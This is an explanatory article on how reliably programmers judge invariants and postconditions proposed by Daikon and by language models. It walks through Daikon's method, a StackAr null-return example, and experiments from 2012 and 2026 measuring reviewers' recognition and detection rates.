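# Whether Programmers Can Reliably Judge Inferred Invariants as Correct

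## What an inferred invariant is and what judging one involves

An invariant is a statement that holds every time a program reaches a given point. For example, a routine that sorts a list always returns it in order, and one that moves money between two accounts leaves their combined balance unchanged. Programmers use invariants to document code, to check a program while it runs and to prove it correct, but they rarely write them down. In *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (2007), Ernst, Perkins and colleagues say this is because the work is tedious and difficult. Since the late 1990s, researchers have therefore built tools that propose invariants automatically. Some of the proposals are wrong, so someone has to decide which to keep. Since the early 2000s, researchers have run experiments to find out how well programmers do this.

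Two places in a function matter most, its start and its end. A *precondition* must hold when other code calls the function. A *postcondition* is a statement about the function's result, or about the state it leaves behind, that must hold whenever the function returns. Take a function that returns the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list is not empty. Its postcondition has two parts: the result is one of the numbers in the list, and no number in the list exceeds it. In Python a programmer can write this as an *assertion*, a line of code that raises an error when the statement in it is false:

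```
assert result in numbers and all(n <= result for n in numbers)
```

A *formal specification* is a statement of required behaviour in a language with an exact meaning, so a machine can check it. Postconditions count as invariants below because they are also claims about every time execution reaches a particular point, in this case the function's exit. An *inferred invariant* is an invariant that a tool proposed from program runs, code or documentation.

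### How Daikon arrives at a proposal

Daikon is the best-known tool of this kind. Its developers introduced the technique in 1999 and still maintain the program. Daikon infers invariants from program executions in four steps.

The tool first adds instructions to the program so that each function writes out the values of its variables on entry and exit. The user then runs the program on a set of tests, which produces a long record of these values.

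Next, Daikon fills in templates. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues count 75, including "x is constant", "x is not zero", "x lies between a and b", "x is less than y", "y = ax + b" and "this list is sorted". Daikon fills the slots with the values available at that point: the function's arguments, its return value, the fields of the object, the values those fields had on entry, and expressions such as "the element of this array at that index", even if they don't appear in the program.

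The tool then checks every filled-in template against every recorded value and discards any that a value contradicts. Suppose a function received 4, 9 and 30 on three calls and returned 5, 10 and 31. The second call rules out both "the argument is constant" and "the argument is even". "The result is the argument plus one" survives. "The argument is at least 4" also survives, but only because none of the three calls happened to pass a smaller number.

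The last step filters the remaining statements. Daikon drops those that follow from others (here, "the result is greater than the argument"). It also estimates how likely a pattern is to appear by chance. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 1999) gives the calculation for the statement "x is never 0". If the recorded values of x fall in a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, and all values in the range are equally likely, then v records will all miss 0 with probability (1 − 1/r)^v. With a range of 20 and 20 records, that is about 36 percent, so the absence of 0 is weak evidence. With 100 records it is about 0.6 percent, and Daikon reports the statement if the user has set the threshold at 1 percent.

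The tool outputs a list of *likely* invariants, some of which may hold only for the runs it observed. In the 1999 paper, Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues ran a textbook program that sums an array on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. The tool recovered the textbook's postcondition, that the result is the sum of the array, but it also reported that the array's length lies between 7 and 13. When they ran the program on 100 arrays of more varied length, "the length is at least 0" replaced that range. The statistical filter doesn't catch this sort of mistake, because it guards against chance and not against gaps in the tests. If a variable is never zero in the tests, more runs only make the filter more likely to accept "nonzero" as an invariant.

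### The language model's route

A language model can write an assertion without running anything, working from the code itself or from an English description, according to *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for this task. The description is often a docstring, the short comment at the head of a Python function. It gives the model the author's account of the function's purpose, which Daikon never has. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions from language models caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, including some that Daikon had missed.

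An LLM's mistakes also differ in that they come from misreading or oversimplifying the description rather than from thin tests. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a function that should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The model's assertion requires that, whenever the function returns True, the list contains a pair closer than the threshold. The model added the condition `i != j` to avoid comparing a number with itself. But i and j are the numbers, not their positions in the list, so the condition also skips separate entries that happen to be equal. For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the function should return True, but the assertion finds no pair to compare and raises an error on that correct answer.

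The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns False. Kaufman and Murali treat this as a separate fault, a lack of *completeness*, since a true assertion can still leave out much of what matters.

### A worked example: the top() method of StackAr

StackAr is a small Java class that researchers have used as a test case for Daikon for over twenty years. It implements a stack, a pile of items in which the last one in is the first one out. The items sit in an array, `theArray`, and the number `topOfStack` holds the position of the uppermost item. Positions count from 0, and −1 means that the stack is empty. The method `push` adds an item, and `top` returns the uppermost item without removing it:

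```
public Object top() {
    if (isEmpty()) return null;
    return theArray[topOfStack];
}
```

In Java, `null` stands for "no object". If the stack is empty, then, a caller gets `null`; otherwise the caller gets the item. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, ran Daikon on this class and print two of the postconditions it reported for `top`:

```
ensures (this.topOfStack == -1) <==> (\result == null);
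ensures (this.topOfStack >= 0)  <==> (\result != null);
```

Here `ensures` marks a postcondition, `\result` is the value the method returns, and the double arrow means "exactly when". In English, `top` returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty, and a non-null value exactly when it is not empty.

Ordinary use confirms this. The first three rows of the table show the kind of record from which Daikon would infer the first statement, and the fourth shows what happens when a caller pushes `null`.

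| What the caller did | topOfStack | top() returns | Is the stack empty? | Is the result null? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created a new stack | −1 | null | yes | yes |
| Then pushed "a" | 0 | "a" | no | no |
| Then pushed "b" | 1 | "b" | no | no |
| Created a new stack and pushed null | 0 | null | no | **yes** |

Nothing in the class prevents the fourth case. `push` stores the `null` in the array and raises `topOfStack` to 0, so `top` finds that the stack is not empty and returns the `null`. Both postconditions are therefore false. Half of the first is true, because an empty stack always gives `null`, but a `null` result does not always mean the stack is empty.

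The same gap appears in other Daikon examples that use this class. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues list an invariant that every item in the stack is non-null, and remark that it comes from tests that never push `null` and that StackAr does not require it. They think it worth reporting anyway, because it reveals a weakness in the tests. The Daikon user manual (2025) includes a sample run on StackAr in which `return != null` appears for a non-empty stack, and explains it as "The return value is never null". That is true of the sample run, but a reader could easily take it as a fact about the class.

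### Correct for the code, correct for the intent

An invariant is *correct for the code* if it is true of every execution of the program as written, and *correct for the intent* if it describes what the program should do, whether or not the code does it. Pushing `null` shows that the postconditions of `top` are not correct for the code. Whether they are correct for the intent depends on what Mark Allen Weiss, the author of StackAr, intended.

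The class's documentation, *Class StackAr*, describes `top` as returning the most recently inserted item, or `null` if the stack is empty, and doesn't restrict what a caller may push. Read literally, this allows a caller to push `null`, so `top` can correctly return `null` for a non-empty stack. The postconditions are then wrong about the intended behaviour as well.

But a programmer could just as well read the `null` result as a signal that the stack was empty. That signal is reliable only if nobody ever stores `null`. On that reading, the postconditions describe the intended use exactly, and the code has a defect because `push` should reject `null` but doesn't. The invariant is then correct for the intent but not for the code. The documentation allows both readings. In another version of the class, Weiss has `top` raise an error on an empty stack, so `null` has no special role, and a programmer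 who knew that version would have little reason to suspect a signal.

An invariant can also be true of a program but describe behaviour nobody wants. Suppose `top` mistakenly returned `theArray[0]`, the oldest item, instead of the newest. Daikon would then report that the result for a non-empty stack equals `theArray[0]`. That would be true of every execution, but it is plainly not how a stack should work. Daikon infers invariants only from the program's behaviour, so it reports the effects of a bug as readily as intended behaviour.

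Most experimenters try to separate the two questions by telling participants to assume that the code is right. Staats and colleagues presented the task as regression testing, in which engineers check that a new version of a program still behaves like the old one, so the program's current behavior counts as correct. They also removed every precondition from their material, because a precondition concerns how other code is meant to call a method, and a tester who has only the method cannot know that. For example, Daikon reports that the capacity requested from StackAr's constructor is never negative, which is a fact about the callers in the tests. Kaufman and Murali likewise asked participants to take the implementation as correct. They count a postcondition as incorrect if it raises an error on at least one input and output that fit the docstring, and as correct otherwise. Programmers at work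 seldom have a guarantee that the code is right, so they also have to consider what it was intended to do.

### Why it is easier to refute than to accept

An invariant covers all executions, so a single *counterexample*, an input or execution that makes it false, is enough to reject it. For `top`, the counterexample was a call to `push(null)`. Accepting an invariant requires judging that no counterexample exists.

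Daikon also infers that `topOfStack` in StackAr is never less than −1. To accept this invariant properly, a reviewer has to check every method that changes the field. The constructor and `makeEmpty` set it to −1, and `push` raises it by one. `pop` and `topAndPop` lower it by one, but only when the stack is not empty, so the value was at least 0 beforehand. If no code outside the class can write to the field, this argument covers every execution. The proof is short only because the class is tiny.

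Staats and colleagues ran into the asymmetry when they prepared the answer key for their experiment. They tried about ten *static checkers*, programs that try to prove annotations from the code without running it and warn when they cannot, but could not get any of them to do the job. They looked for counterexamples instead. They ran 100,000 random tests on each class, then a purpose-built test program for 24 hours. Finally, three of the researchers studied each remaining invariant by hand, looking for a counterexample or a reason why there was none. They labeled an invariant "correct" if they found no counterexample. The invariants they labeled "incorrect" are therefore certain to be wrong, but they acknowledge that some labeled "correct" may be wrong too.

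They expected participants to do the same on a smaller scale, either thinking of a counterexample or accepting the invariant. This is reasonable, but how much a failed search supports the invariant depends on how thorough the search was. The answer sheet doesn't show that, because a reviewer who never thought of pushing `null` gives the same answer as one who proved the invariant.

### The two errors and the harm they do

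A reviewer can make two mistakes. *False acceptance* is judging an incorrect invariant correct, and *false rejection* is judging a correct one incorrect. Experiments measure these mistakes through the *recognition rate*, the share of correct invariants that people judge correct, and the *detection rate*, the share of incorrect invariants that people judge incorrect. Overall accuracy can be high even when one of these rates is low. If a tool proposes 100 invariants, 80 of them correct, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 80 percent of the time, with a recognition rate of 100 percent and a detection rate of zero.

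In testing, an accepted invariant serves as a *test oracle*, which decides whether the outcome of a test is right. An incorrect one raises false alarms about correct behaviour. According to Staats and colleagues, testers then lose time working out that the alarm is false, or fail to work it out and "repair" correct code, or lose faith in the tool and stop using it. The alarm may come long after the invariant was accepted, when nobody remembers where the check came from. Rejecting a correct invariant loses a check that might have caught a real fault. Staats and colleagues think this is the milder error, because a careful user who tries to demonstrate the supposed counterexample will find that it does not work.

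In verification, where a checker tries to prove that code meets its specification, rejecting a correct invariant can prevent a proof. For example, `top` checks only that the stack is not empty (`topOfStack` is not −1) before reading the array at `topOfStack`. If a reviewer has rejected the invariant that `topOfStack` is never less than −1, the checker cannot rule out −2 and warns of an error that can never occur.

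In verification, accepting a wrong invariant is harmful when the invariant is true of the code but doesn't match the intent. If a statement is false of the code, a sound checker will fail to prove it and the user gets a warning, unless the statement was added as an assumption, in which case everything proved from it is in doubt. A statement that is true of the code but misses its purpose passes without warning. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.5 made separate attempts at one program and wrote a postcondition that was too weak, one that was too strong and one that was right. The verifier, Dafny, successfully checked the program's body against all three, and only test cases with known answers exposed the two bad ones. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), a benchmark of preconditions and postconditions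 that models write from English descriptions, similarly reports that adding automatically generated tests to a manually prepared set exposed wrong specifications that would otherwise have passed as correct.

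## Students classifying Daikon's invariants (2012)

In 2012 Staats and colleagues measured how often people make each of these errors on Daikon's output. They gave 30 students in South Korea a printed Java class annotated with Daikon's invariants and asked them to mark each invariant as correct or incorrect. The only earlier user study of Daikon they knew of had left the impression that people can identify wrong invariants fairly easily. But participants in that study had a static checker, and its researchers mainly measured whether people could get a program to verify.

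### The students and their task

The experiment ran twice. At KAIST, a technical university in Daejeon, 11 graduate students took part during an advanced software engineering course. At Kyungpook National University (KNU) in Daegu, 20 undergraduates came to an optional seminar, but one declined to finish, leaving 19.

Each student received one of three classes at random. `StackAr`, the stack from the worked example, has 35 statements. `Matrix` comes from JAMA, a linear algebra package for Java, and `PolyFunction`, which represents a polynomial, comes from the Math4J package. Both classes were too long for the time available, so the researchers removed near-duplicate methods and any that needed a good knowledge of linear algebra or calculus. That left `Matrix` with 135 statements at KAIST and 122 at KNU, and `PolyFunction` with 150 at KAIST and 110 at KNU.

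The researchers used the test generator Randoop to write 1,000 random tests of each class, then ran Daikon on them. They chose 1,000 because most of the resulting invariants were correct but wrong ones were still common. They removed the preconditions instead of telling participants to assume they were true, because several were plainly false and this made the postconditions confusing to people in the pilot runs. The remaining items were postconditions and class invariants, which are statements about an object that should hold whenever no method is changing it. Each student had between 84 and 127 to judge, written in the Java Modeling Language (JML), a notation that looks much like Java.

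Each session began with a talk on what invariants are, with examples of correct and incorrect ones. The students then spent 25 minutes at KAIST, or 20 at KNU, with only the code and wrote five invariants, a task meant to make them read all of the class's code. After that they had 60 minutes at KAIST, or 35 at KNU, to classify Daikon's list. They could leave an item blank, and they had to assume the code was correct.

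All the students worked on paper because KNU did not have enough computers, so they could not run the code or test suspected counterexamples. At an even pace, a student with the `Matrix` class had about 28 seconds per invariant at KAIST and about 24 at KNU. Some invariants, such as the claim that `topOfStack` is never less than −1, take much longer to judge. However, Staats and colleagues report that people in the pilot runs understood the classes in about half the time allowed.

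### How the researchers fixed the right answers

The answer key came from the search for counterexamples described earlier, which began with random tests and ended with manual inspection. A compiler turned the JML invariants into runtime checks, so any test that violated one raised an error. Randoop generated a hundred times as many tests for this search as Daikon had used to infer the invariants. The researchers had noticed gaps in Randoop's tests, so they also wrote their own random tester for each class.

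An invariant was labelled "correct" if this search found no counterexample, so any mistakes in the answer key are likely to be incorrect invariants that are unusually hard to refute. A student would be marked right for accepting one of these and wrong for rejecting it. Few students would notice a flaw that three researchers had missed, so these mistakes would mostly inflate the students' scores. Staats and colleagues add that scores vary so much from person to person that a few wrong labels would be unlikely to change the conclusions.

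### How often the students were right

The table gives each group's average recognition and detection rates, with the lowest and highest individual scores in brackets. Staats and colleagues do not list each group's size, but only the sizes shown fit their averages.

| Class and site | Students | Correct / incorrect invariants | Recognition rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackAr, KAIST | 3 | 55 / 30 | 90.9% (89–93) | 55.5% (30–97) |
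| Matrix, KAIST | 4 | 104 / 23 | 75.9% (48–96) | 73.9% (61–91) |
| PolyFunction, KAIST | 4 | 98 / 26 | 71.4% (63–80) | 46.1% (23–58) |
| StackAr, KNU | 7 | 55 / 30 | 74.5% (45–96) | 41.4% (20–83) |
| Matrix, KNU | 6 | 70 / 18 | 69.0% (40–96) | 60.1% (50–67) |
| PolyFunction, KNU | 6 | 70 / 14 | 68.3% (31–94) | 54.7% (7–86) |

All six groups classified correct invariants more accurately than incorrect ones. Averaged over students, the recognition rate was 78 percent at KAIST and 71 percent at KNU, while the detection rate was 59 percent at KAIST and 52 percent at KNU. The gap was over 30 points for `StackAr` at both sites but only 2 points for `Matrix` at KAIST.

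The researchers used a paired permutation test to check whether the gap between students' recognition and detection rates could be due to chance. If correct and incorrect invariants were equally hard to judge, it would not matter which of a student's two rates had which label. The test therefore swaps the labels for some students and not others, in every possible combination (2,048 for 11 students), and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Chance alone would produce such a gap about 4 times in 100 at KAIST (p = 0.038) and 4 times in 1,000 at KNU (p = 0.004).

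Anyone quoting the study should use the numbers in its table of scores, because some figures elsewhere in the paper disagree with it. In the abstract, Staats and colleagues write that students on average misjudged 9.1 to 31.7 percent of correct invariants, which matches the table. In the introduction, they give the upper figure as 39.8 percent, which matches nothing else in the paper. In the results, they give the lowest average detection rate at KAIST as 41.6 percent, but the table has 46.1, probably because two digits were swapped.

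The table seems to count invariants that students left blank as wrong answers. According to a footnote, the statistics cover only the invariants that a student marked, but every individual score in the table works out to a whole number of invariants out of the full set, for example 9, 12 and 29 out of 30. Students typically left few items blank (group medians ranged from 0 to 13.7 percent), but the share they misjudged must be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

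A reviewer who accepted every invariant unread would be right 65 percent of the time on StackAr, where 65 percent of the invariants were correct. The KAIST students did better, with about 78 percent right overall. The other five groups of students scored 2 to 17 points lower than such a reviewer would.

The students' judgements still had some value. They caught about half of the incorrect invariants, whereas someone who accepted three quarters of the list at random would reject only a quarter of them. Every group did clearly better than that kind of guessing, so the students could tell correct invariants from incorrect ones to some extent. But they also rejected many correct invariants.

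These rejections surprised the researchers, who had expected people hardly ever to reject a correct invariant, since it has no counterexample. An *acceptance bias*, a tendency to judge things correct whether or not they are, can't explain the rejections, because it would push the recognition rate towards 100 percent. Presumably some students misread the invariant or imagined an execution that the code does not allow.

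Students differed widely in how many incorrect invariants they caught. The three KAIST students who classified StackAr's invariants recognised 49, 50 and 51 of the 55 correct ones, but one caught 29 of the 30 incorrect ones while the others caught 12 and 9. At KNU, one student caught a single incorrect `PolyFunction` invariant out of 14 and another caught 12. An average detection rate of about 50 percent therefore describes few of the students, and a team that relies on one reviewer could get a reviewer at either extreme.

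### Program size

The researchers expected students to do better on smaller and simpler programs. At KNU they compared the three classes two at a time and found no significant difference in either rate. The closest to significance was the difference in detection rate between `StackAr` and `Matrix` (p = 0.06), but it was the opposite of what they expected. Students caught 41 percent of the incorrect invariants in `StackAr`, which has 35 statements, and 60 percent in `Matrix`, which has 122. The KAIST groups were too small to test, but `Matrix` had the highest detection rate there too.

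This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With six or seven people in a group, a gap of 19 points was not statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of size. Each student also saw only one class, so a difference between classes may be a difference between the students who had them. The largest class had 150 statements, which is small for working software. The comparison does show that a short program isn't enough for people to judge invariants reliably, since the StackAr students at KNU had the shortest program and missed more than half of the incorrect invariants.

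### The search for causes

Staats and colleagues had also expected that nearly everyone would judge a given invariant correctly or nearly everyone would judge it incorrectly. A tool could then stop reporting the invariants that people misjudge. In some sets, more than half of the correct invariants were judged correctly by everyone, but for the rest, the share of students who were right varied over the whole range. No set had more than six invariants that nobody judged correctly.

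Part of that spread is chance, since only three or four people judged each invariant at KAIST. To check whether some invariants really are harder than others, the researchers compared the share of students who misjudged each invariant with the average overall score of the students who judged it correctly. In 10 of the 12 sets the two rose together, with correlations between 0.32 and 1.0 (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect correlation). They concluded that some invariants are inherently harder to judge, and that good judges cope better with the difficulty.

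The conclusion doesn't follow, because the same pattern would appear if all invariants were equally hard. Suppose one student has a 90 percent chance of judging any invariant correctly and another has a 50 percent chance. When both are right, their average score is 70. When only one is right, it is nine times as likely to be the stronger student, so the average score of the correct student is 86. The students who judged an invariant correctly would have a higher average score when there were fewer of them, even though no invariant was harder. The correlation of 1.0 came from the incorrect StackAr invariants at KAIST, where one student caught 29 and the others caught 12 and 9, so it may be due in good part to that student.

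The researchers looked for features that would predict errors. For the invariants, they tried the operators, the length, the number of variables and the number of Daikon's helper functions. For the students, they tried grades, years of programming experience and confidence in their understanding of invariants. No correlation was higher than 0.3, and none was consistent across classes and sites. Combining several features in a regression did not help either.

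This result is more convincing for the invariants than for the students. Each set contained dozens of invariants, so a strong link between, say, length and difficulty should have shown up. But there were only 30 students, so a correlation would have to be above about 0.36 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Experience might help somewhat, but this experiment would probably have missed the effect.

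### Three kinds of invariant that misled most people

The statistics did not explain the students' mistakes, so each researcher went through the incorrect invariants that more than 80 percent of students had misjudged and looked for reasons. They found three patterns.

Some methods return a special value, such as 0, −1 or `null`, to signal an unusual state, but can occasionally return the same value in normal use. For example, most students accepted that a `null` result from StackAr's `top` method means the stack is empty.

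Some inferred invariants are incorrect because a method lets a caller change an object's fields without any check. The `Matrix` class keeps its numbers in an array and records the number of rows and columns separately. Daikon inferred that these agree, as they should in any matrix. But a caller can set the number of rows to a value that doesn't fit the array, and the next method call will then violate the invariant. Students correctly rejected more than 80 percent of the `Matrix` invariants of this sort and overlooked only a handful. This may be why `Matrix` had the highest detection rate at both sites, since a student who notices one unchecked method can reject many invariants at once.

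The last pattern comes from the notation. Daikon reported this postcondition for the method that creates a matrix:

```
ensures pairwiseEqual(this.A, A);
```

The method receives an array `A` and the numbers of rows and columns, and it stores the array in the field `this.A`. The postcondition uses Daikon's helper function `pairwiseEqual` to check that `A` and `this.A` are equal, element by element. The legal but pointless call `Matrix(null, 0, 0)` makes the postcondition false, because `pairwiseEqual` returns false whenever it compares anything with `null`, even another `null`. The students had the source code of the helper functions in their handouts, so they could have found this, but they would have had to doubt a postcondition that seemed trivially true because both names refer to the same array.

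In all three patterns, the false invariant is close to the class's evident purpose. Staats and colleagues describe such invariants as reasonable and possibly intended, and they think people misjudge them because they match what people already expect of the program. Many of these invariants are arguably correct for the intent but not for the code, and some students may have been judging the intent even though the researchers had asked about the code. This makes some of the false acceptances look less serious. A tester who adopted the `pairwiseEqual` check would get a false alarm only if somebody built a matrix from no data, though that alarm would be very hard to explain.

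These patterns cover only the worst cases. Most of the invariants that caused trouble misled only some students, and the researchers found no explanation for those invariants.

### How far the results carry

Most participants were not professional developers, and the code was new to them. Staats and colleagues respond that developers often maintain other people's code under time pressure, and that experience and grades did not predict success. The evidence for the second point is limited, because it consists of correlations among 30 people. The researchers chose to measure classification by itself, and suggest that later studies measure how invariants help with a particular task, such as finding a bug.

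The task was harder than normal work in some ways, because the students could not run the code, write a quick test, or ask what a method was for. It was easier in others. The classes were short and self-contained, and one was a textbook data structure. The researchers had just explained, with examples, that some of Daikon's invariants would be wrong, and the students had studied the code for at least 20 minutes before they saw the first invariant. It is hard to say which conditions mattered more, but being unable to run the code seems to have been the students' most important disadvantage. Comparing the two sites doesn't settle the question. KAIST students did better overall, but they were graduates, had more time to work and received a longer introduction, and any of these could be the reason.

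The share of incorrect invariants also matters, and in the students' lists it was between 17 and 35 percent. Staats and colleagues thought this was typical, because an earlier study of Eiffel programs had found that 10 percent of inferred assertions were wrong on average, and up to 60 percent in some cases. The share is much higher in large projects. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, ran Daikon on large C# projects and labelled its invariants for 35 methods by hand. They judged 32 percent valid, 43 percent invalid and 26 percent irrelevant to the method. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, sampled 50 Daikon invariants from six widely used Java projects and found that 38 (76 percent) held only in the tests.

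Nobody knows how the students would have done with lists like these. People who keep finding errors may become more suspicious, which would raise the detection rate and lower the recognition rate. They may also get tired and stop reading carefully. Many of the bad invariants in real projects are easier to dismiss than those in the three patterns. For example, Hellendoorn and colleagues describe an invariant that a counter is always zero when a method adds to it, which was inferred because each test used its counter only once.

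### Later evidence

No direct replication of the 2012 experiment seems to exist. The closest is the study by Kaufman and Murali, which does not cite it. Their programmers recognised 74 percent of correct assertions and detected 49 percent of incorrect ones, while the 30 students in 2012 averaged 74 and 54 percent. The two experiments used different programming languages, sources of invariants and sorts of participants, so the agreement is partly luck. But it makes it less likely that the gap between recognising correct invariants and detecting incorrect ones comes from something peculiar to the Korean classrooms.

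In *CrowdOracles*, Pastore, Mariani and Fraser showed crowdsourced workers assertions that reflected a program's current behaviour and asked whether these matched the documentation. A mismatch would mean a bug in the program. They consider the approach workable, but say that getting useful results from the crowd is difficult.

There is also some evidence about experienced people with enough time, though it comes from researchers labelling data for their own work. Hellendoorn and colleagues used four raters with at least five years of software development each. Two of them judged every invariant separately, and could look at the documentation, the surrounding class and the code that called the method. Their ratings conflicted on about 25 of the 499 invariants, mostly over whether an invariant was relevant. Four conflicts remained unresolved after discussion.

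In the study by Arvan and colleagues, two of the researchers judged 100 invariants without knowing which tool had proposed each one. They agreed on 89, for a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were far more consistent than the students, who all classified the same 30 invariants and had scores ranging from 9 to 29.

But two experts can agree and both be wrong, for example if neither thinks of a caller who pushes `null`, and neither team had a separate answer key that would reveal such mistakes. Hellendoorn and colleagues acknowledge that their own count of valid invariants is probably a little too high, because their raters marked a relevant invariant invalid only when they had convincing evidence against it. In the 2026 study, the two reviewers disagreed on 11 invariants, and one of them had to be wrong each time. Even people who build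 such tools, working without a time limit and on a small sample, therefore made at least 11 mistakes in 200 judgements.

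## Programmers judging assertions written by a language model (2026)

The students in the 2012 study judged invariants that Daikon had inferred from test runs. In July 2026, Kaufman and Murali, with Yuriy Brun and Madeline Endres, released a preprint about programmers judging postconditions that a language model had written from English descriptions. They set out to test whether English comments explaining the assertions, which a model can easily add, would help people judge them. They expected the comments to help, but they did not. Early in the analysis, they also saw a much larger gap than expected between how well people judged correct and incorrect assertions, so they added further analyses and a second, smaller study to find out why.

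### The programmers and their task

The researchers advertised on computing mailing lists and Slack channels at three large public universities in the United States, and asked contacts at software companies to share the invitation. Each participant received a $12 gift card. Of the 106 people who submitted the survey, the researchers kept the 86 who met their conditions, which included passing three attention checks. Two thirds of these were professional developers. Their average age was 27, and most had between one and ten years of programming experience and had written at least a few assertions. Excluding inattentive participants probably makes the results slightly better than they would be on a real team, where reviewers aren't screened this way.

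Kaufman and Murali chose 26 functions from HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems that researchers use to test code-writing models, with one correct and one incorrect postcondition for each function. Each HumanEval problem has a docstring and a working solution. For each item, participants saw a function and one postcondition, with or without a comment, and said whether the postcondition was correct, how complete it was, and how confident they were.

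Each participant had ten postconditions to judge, but the researchers counted only 737 answers, fewer than nine per person. They discarded 18 of these because the participant had taken less than 20 seconds. Participants spent an average of 133.5 seconds per item, about five times as long as the students in 2012 had for each item.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had already generated the postconditions for *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* by asking several models to turn HumanEval docstrings into assertions. They ran the working solution on a large set of test inputs, checked the assertion against each input and output, and labelled it incorrect if there was a single error. As in the 2012 answer key, "correct" means only that no test refuted the assertion. Wrong labels should be rare, because the functions are short and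 each has many tests.

### Two functions with opposite results

The function `common` takes two lists and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. Its docstring gives two examples, one of which is that `common([5, 3, 2, 8], [3, 2])` returns `[2, 3]`. Here are two assertions for it, invented for illustration and not taken from the study:

```
assert return_value == sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
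assert return_value == sorted(x for x in l1 if x in l2)
```

The first assertion is correct. It converts both lists to sets, which removes repeats, then sorts the values they share. The second assertion keeps each item of the first list that also occurs in the second list, and sorts those. It holds for both examples in the docstring and reads almost like the docstring. But it fails for the lists `[5, 5, 1]` and `[5]`, because the function returns `[5]` and the assertion requires `[5, 5]`. To reject it, a reader has to think of a first list with a repeated value.

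Programmers recognised the correct postcondition for `common` 92 percent of the time and detected the incorrect one 10 percent of the time, the widest gap of all 26 functions. These percentages are consistent with 12 of 13 people and 1 of 10. `has_close_elements` ranked second among the functions where people accepted too much. Only 18 percent detected its incorrect postcondition, which is the earlier example that skips equal entries.

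For `match_parens` the pattern reversed. 82 percent of programmers detected the incorrect postcondition, but only 18 percent recognised the correct one. According to its docstring, reprinted in *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (2022), the function checks whether two strings made only of round brackets can be joined in some order so that every bracket is matched. For `()(` and `)` the answer is "Yes".

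The table suggests that programmers were not unusually good at catching mistakes on that function, although they appear to have been. It gives the share of programmers who accepted each version, for the three functions with the largest gaps between the two rates and the two with the smallest.

| Function | What it should return | Accepted the correct version | Accepted the incorrect version |
|---|---|---|---|
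| `common` | The values that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | Whether two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | Whether two strings of brackets can join into a balanced one | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | The largest even number between x and y, or −1 if there is none | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | Whether three numbers are all integers and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

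In the first three rows, programmers gave nearly the same verdict whichever version they saw. They accepted either version of `common` and rejected either version of `match_parens`, so they scored high on one version and low on the other. They clearly told correct assertions from incorrect ones only for `any_int`. Each figure comes from 10 to 18 people, so the exact numbers could easily have been different, but a difference as large as the one for `any_int` is unlikely to be due to chance.

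Programmers may reject a correct postcondition because it seems too weak. Suppose an assertion for `match_parens` requires that, whenever the answer is "Yes", the two strings together contain as many opening as closing brackets. This is always true, but it does not fully define the function, because the strings `)(` and `)(` contain equal numbers of each bracket and still cannot be balanced. A reader who takes the assertion as a test for "Yes" will think of that pair and reject the assertion as wrong when it is only incomplete. The function returns "No" for that pair, and the assertion requires nothing in that case.

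### Recognition, detection, confidence and time

Across all 26 functions, programmers recognised 73.9 percent of the correct postconditions and detected 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. The odds of a right answer were about 2.8 to 1 for correct postconditions and slightly worse than even for incorrect ones, an odds ratio of 2.94. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences in programmers' ability and in item difficulty.

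Half the items were correct, but the programmers accepted about 62 percent. Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations. People may lean towards accepting what an AI system proposes, or finding a fault may take more mental work than confirming that there is none. The 2012 results favour the second explanation, or at least one unrelated to AI, because the students showed a similar gap when judging Daikon's output.

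Participants' confidence did not indicate whether their judgments were right. They rated it on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was between 3.98 and 4.14 for every combination of correct or incorrect postcondition and right or wrong judgment. Neither factor made a significant difference. A team therefore could not rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals to double-check.

Time did differ, mainly for incorrect postconditions. People took 123 seconds when they caught the error and 97 when they missed it. For correct postconditions, they took about as long when they were right (103 seconds) as when they were wrong (108). These figures are all below the overall mean of 133.5 seconds, presumably because the researchers analysed time on a logarithmic scale, which gives very slow answers less weight. Kaufman and Murali conclude that finding an error takes effort and that people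 often accept a plausible assertion quickly.

This doesn't show that making everyone spend another 26 seconds would raise the detection rate. Taking longer may help reviewers catch errors, but they may also take longer because they have already noticed something odd and want to check it. The think-aloud study described below includes many examples of reviewers slowing down for this second reason.

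### Whether an explanation helps

Participants saw each postcondition in one of five conditions, without a comment or with one of four kinds that a language model had generated. The kinds differ in how the comment relates to what the assertion really checks. For the correct assertion about `common` above, invented examples would be:

- exact: the result holds the values found in both lists, each once, in ascending order
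- under-specified, leaving out part of what the assertion checks: the result is in ascending order
- over-specified, claiming more than the assertion checks: the result holds the shared values in order, and the function has not changed either list
- incorrect: the result holds every value found in either list

Before running the experiment, the researchers publicly registered their predictions that comments would improve people's judgements and that the effect would depend on the comment's quality. Contrary to the first prediction, comments, even exact ones, did not significantly improve accuracy for either correct or incorrect postconditions. People also took longer with a comment, between 105 and 115 seconds compared with about 94 seconds without one, and they took longest with exact comments.

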